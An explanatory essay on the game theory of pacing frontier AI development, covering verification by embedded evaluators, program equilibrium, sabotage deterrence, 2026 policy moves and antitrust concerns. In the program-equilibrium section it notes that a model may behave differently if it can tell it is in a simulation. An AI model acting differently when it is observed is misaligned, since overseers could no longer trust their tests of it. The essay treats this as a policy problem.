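A regulator can require the test before any harm occurs. In a passage that Zvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues for both regulation and liability. He says that companies that obey AI regulations should still be liable for harm they cause carelessly, but that liability alone can't ensure safety.

Enforcing rules against racing depends on detecting violations. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the fine needed to deter racing is 2 points if inspectors find every hidden training run, but rises to 8 if they find only one in four.

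Governments can also pay for safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms and a safety threshold, faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. With the values used earlier and a constant hazard, raising the speed of safety progress from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the minimum hazard rate at which pacing is possible from 10 to 4 percent a year. The rate above which racing stops being an equilibrium falls from 25 to 10 percent. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance beyond the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

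### Checking on rivals

Information alone can be enough for cooperation in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone must also be able to respond to what it reveals. This is why hidden progress made pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Amodei's main proposal for verification is to place outside evaluators inside each company and give them roughly the same access as employees. In his September essay, he compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, so they might notice a powerful system used only internally.

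A company that agrees to this has to show outsiders its most valuable secrets. According to Zvi, the labs have let evaluators in but haven't given them everything that employee-like access implies, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators may also hesitate to report a client that pays them a lot. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. Evaluators would depend less on any one developer if all developers paid into a shared fund.

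Even honest inspectors make mistakes. Suppose one developer in 20 is cheating, and inspectors catch 90 percent of the cheaters but also wrongly accuse 10 percent of the other developers. Only about a third of their accusations are then correct. An agreement that ended at the first accusation would soon collapse even though nearly every developer was complying, so an agreement needs a way to investigate accusations before anyone retaliates.

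### A race that somebody can win

Repeated dealings do less to encourage cooperation in a race, because the game may end when somebody wins. A winner with a decisive lead no longer needs the others' cooperation, and the others can't punish it.

Suppose two developers each receive 3 a year if both pace and 1 if both race, while a developer that races alone receives 5 and the other receives 0. If each threatens to race permanently once the other does, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.5. A 50 percent chance each year that one developer wins for good lowers a discount factor of 0.9 to 0.45. Continued pacing is then worth 3/(1 − 0.45), or about 5.5, while racing from now on is worth about 5.8.

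That comparison leaves out the prize for winning. Suppose the winner gets 10 points, each developer is equally likely to win if both behave alike, and a developer that races while the other paces has a 75 percent chance of winning if the race ends that year. In the first two rows below, the race has a 50 percent chance of ending each year. In the last row, that chance falls to 20 percent while both developers pace.

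| | Keep pacing | Race from now on |
|---|---|---|
| No prize | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| A prize of 10 | 10.0 | 11.6 |
| A prize of 10, and pacing delays the end | 14.3 | 11.6 |

The prize makes racing more tempting, but the last row shows that a slowdown can help sustain itself. When developers slow down, a win by any of them next year becomes less likely, so they have more to lose if cooperation breaks down. Conversely, developers who expect a race expect it to end soon, so they have less reason to hold back.

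Faster detection also helps, because a round lasts as long as a rival takes to notice and respond. If that takes three months instead of a year, the discount factor per round rises from 0.45 to about 0.82, since somebody is much less likely to win within three months. Pacing is then better than racing, even with the prize and a 50 percent annual chance that the race ends.

Developers could also agree in advance to share the prize equally, which would remove the extra reward for winning. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because someone would have to collect from a company or state that had just become more powerful than everyone else.

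### Promises that depend on each other

Suppose A and B can sign a contract that commits both to hold back, but only if both sign. If B signs, A gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing, because without a contract they both race. If B refuses, A gets 1 either way. Signing therefore never makes A worse off, and the same is true for B. The contracts that Cobben and colleagues offered AI models did not depend on both players signing, so one player could take advantage of the other's commitment.

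*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a conditional commitment among AI developers. They test their models for dangerous capabilities, and if one model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work and notifies the others, who pause similar work. They resume once they have adequate safeguards. A developer that reports a danger doesn't fall behind as long as the others keep their promise. But it can still avoid a pause by making its tests too easy, so someone else may have to run the tests.

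### Programs that read each other

Courts normally enforce contracts, but in 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how players could cooperate without a court if they acted through computer programs that could read each other. Suppose A submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If B submits the same program, both cooperate and each gets 3. If B submits any other program, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once.

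Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. He proved that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. The folk theorem gives roughly the same result for patient players in a repeated game.

Requiring an exact match is fragile, because one extra comma is enough to cause defection between programs that behave identically. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more flexible program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. After about 20 steps on average, one simulated copy cooperates without running another simulation. The program simulating that copy then cooperates too, as does each one above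 it, up to the original players. A program that always defects gets only 1.2 on average against this one, less than it would get by cooperating.

These theorems are hard to apply to real AI systems for several reasons. A developer's managers can change their minds after showing someone their code, so a program would have to control the decision itself. Researchers also can't reliably predict what a large neural network will do in a new situation by inspecting its billions of weights. They could run the model to find out, but it may behave differently if it can tell that it is in a simulation. Each side must also be sure that the program it inspected is the one the other is running. Finally, a rival that can read a model's weights can copy the model.

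Reading each other's code doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, and one side could use its program to threaten to race unless the other accepts an unfair deal. A much simpler program might be more practical, such as one that stops chips from continuing a large training run without confirmation that the rival's chips are observing the same limit. People could inspect that program without understanding the AI system, though they would still have to trust the hardware.

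### Threatening a rival's project

States may also try to deter each other from racing by threatening to sabotage or destroy data centres. Fudenberg and Koh note that Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) and the AI Futures Project (2026) have outlined how such threats might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. Hendrycks and colleagues named the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. An attack could range from secretly corrupting a training run to bombing a data centre.

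If sabotage would reduce a lone racer's payoff from 5 to 0, the threat of it makes restraint more attractive than racing when the attack has more than a 40 percent chance of success. The racer also has to believe the threat. Suppose a state that has fallen behind gets 0, successful sabotage would bring it back to 1, and an attempt carries a 5 percent risk of a war in which it would lose 20 points. With an even chance of success, attacking is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the state would rather accept defeat. If the risk of war is only 1 percent, attacking is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The threat is therefore most convincing when leaders think war is unlikely, though they may be wrong.

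A state could also attack by mistake. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers, and a crash caused by a software fault might look like sabotage. Fear of attack also gives states a reason to hide their projects, but inspectors can only verify an agreement if states disclose them, and an attacker could use the list of disclosed sites to choose targets. Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger of such an attack is a reason not to race at all, whereas a policy of deterrence depends on keeping that danger real.

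### What changed in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models, took effect in February and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An unconditional pledge to pause reassures rivals in a stag hunt but lets them take advantage of it in a prisoner's dilemma. The new condition depends on Anthropic's lead, not on whether rivals hold back. In June, Anthropic came closer to a conditional promise when it said it would slow down if others verifiably did.

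In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. Fortune (2026) describes the need to verify any slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The letter showed how many insiders wanted the option of slowing down, though it changed no company's payoffs. *Create option value for international cooperation*, a set of recommendations from the think tank IFP, later proposed that American and Chinese officials use their talks to prepare verification measures.

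Amodei published his three-step plan on 12 September: evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman soon announced that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This exchange mainly changed what information was available. It also resembled the start of tit for tat, though the first move was relatively easy to copy because admitting evaluators doesn't require a company to slow down.

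The White House accord of 29 September also concerned information, but most of it stays within each company. As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the six companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. A rival learns little from a report to another company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The commitments are voluntary for now, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies did agree to meet to develop common standards, and the text allows that lawmakers might later make the commitments law.

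The United States and China agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they were setting up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Although neither the warning channel nor the regular talks limit the speed of development, the channel could keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, and the talks give each side future cooperation that it could lose by breaking an agreement.

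Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* reports an interview in which Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping, meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions. If both governments kept to this, neither could win a game of chicken by putting a machine in control of its missiles. But outsiders would find it very hard to check whether an officer was really making the decision.

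Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei went further on 30 November, proposing a law that would require companies at or near the frontier to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, submit to outside tests and admit evaluators. The authorities could stop companies from training or using a model that failed to meet safety standards for its level of capability. The law would change the payoffs for every American developer at once, including those that wouldn't take these steps voluntarily.

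The law would also require developers to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Suppose AI could design and train the next generation in ten days. A developer could then complete 36 generations a year with no wait, 15 with the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out, and fewer than four with a 90-day wait. A developer could weaken the rule by dividing a large advance into steps too small to count, or by using an older model for the research during the wait.

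Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. Lotz reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, no developer would do this alone. Anthropic may have thought it would gain more from better security than it lost from the delay, or it may value a safer industry enough to accept a loss. In either case, racing as fast as possible wasn't its dominant strategy that month, though the delay doesn't show that Anthropic would accept a much longer one.

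On the same day, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other labs had comparable standards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards that would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed agreed capability thresholds.

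OpenAI favours basing those thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model that on average gives the correct next word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and a better model has a lower one. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, notes that outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI published. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. If a limit covered only perplexity, developers could keep racing by improving what it doesn't measure.

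### A slowdown or a cartel

Companies that fix prices have also escaped a prisoner's dilemma. Each could win customers by undercutting the others, but all of them earn more if none does. Competition law is meant to keep them in the dilemma, because their customers benefit from the lower prices.

A pacing agreement could be illegal for the same reason. The American law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could regard it as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. A statute that protects some joint research would protect such an agreement only in part. Amodei has therefore asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits (Miller 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request a ruse.

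Critics have good reason to look at who gains from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A slowdown can preserve the leaders' positions even if they propose it sincerely. The American Conservative adds that costly rules would hurt newcomers most.

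A slowdown that is profitable for the companies isn't necessarily a pretext. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down only because doing so raises their expected profits, but the slowdown also prevents disasters. It benefits everyone else if the added safety is worth more than what they lose by waiting. If a delay costs customers $500 billion in lost benefits and lowers the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by 0.2 percentage points, the expected gain is only $200 billion, so the delay isn't worth it. It would be worth it if it lowered the chance by a full percentage point, because the expected gain would then be $1 trillion.

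If a law sets the limit, companies don't need an agreement with each other, which avoids much of the antitrust problem. A law also leaves the decision to people who don't profit from it directly. The leading companies may still lobby for requirements that only they can afford. Amodei proposes limiting the rules to developers near the frontier. That exempts small firms, but only until they become serious competitors, which is when the leaders would most like to slow them down.

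### Rivals who don't join

An agreement among American companies doesn't bind developers elsewhere. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If the leaders slowed to half speed and their rivals did not slow down, a six-month lead would last a year and a 12-month lead would last two. Either lead would last longer if the rivals relied on copying the leaders, since they would have less to copy.

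Publishing a model's weights creates a separate difficulty, because anyone with enough hardware can then run or modify the model, and its developer can't recall it. A government can forbid the next release, but it can't make every existing user observe a waiting period.

China may also suspect that a slowdown is meant to keep it behind. The state-run newspaper Global Times, which Alberto quotes, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from global AI governance. The plan gives some grounds for suspicion because it combines international coordination with continued export controls on chips, which Amodei regards as a safeguard against authoritarian governments. For a country that is already behind, a mutual slowdown without access to better chips may be worse than a race it still has some chance of winning. In that case, better inspections wouldn't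 persuade it to join. It would need something in return, such as supervised access to chips or a share of the benefits.

### Who restrains the regulator

Critics also disagree about how much power a government should use. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that some AI safety experts think Amodei's proposal is too weak to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI that is too powerful for people to control. A ban would remove the most dangerous option from the game for everyone under American law, but it would need officials who could find and stop violators.

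In remarks reported by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei devotes pages to making AI do what people want but none to making the officials who would control it do so. An agency that can enter every AI company and stop any training run could favour the government's friends or exempt the government's own projects. If restraint is meant to keep people from losing influence, an unaccountable regulator could defeat that purpose by taking their influence away even if AI did not.

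The US government already has some of this power. In July, Fortune described the Trump administration as restricting and selectively releasing advanced models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had suspended two models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. The government intervened without a safety law, and the lack of one left companies and the public with fewer ways to challenge its decisions.

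Amodei's proposal requires clear procedures before the authorities can stop a model, and leaves states free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Courts could review each order from a national regulator, and legislators could make its powers expire unless they voted to renew them. The monitors in the long-lasting commons Ostrom studied were also accountable, since they were users themselves or answered to the users. The regulator could publish its reasons and the evaluators' findings, without trade secrets, so that voters could judge both the companies and the officials. These checks take time, though, and a regulator facing a fast-moving danger would have a strong argument for setting them aside.
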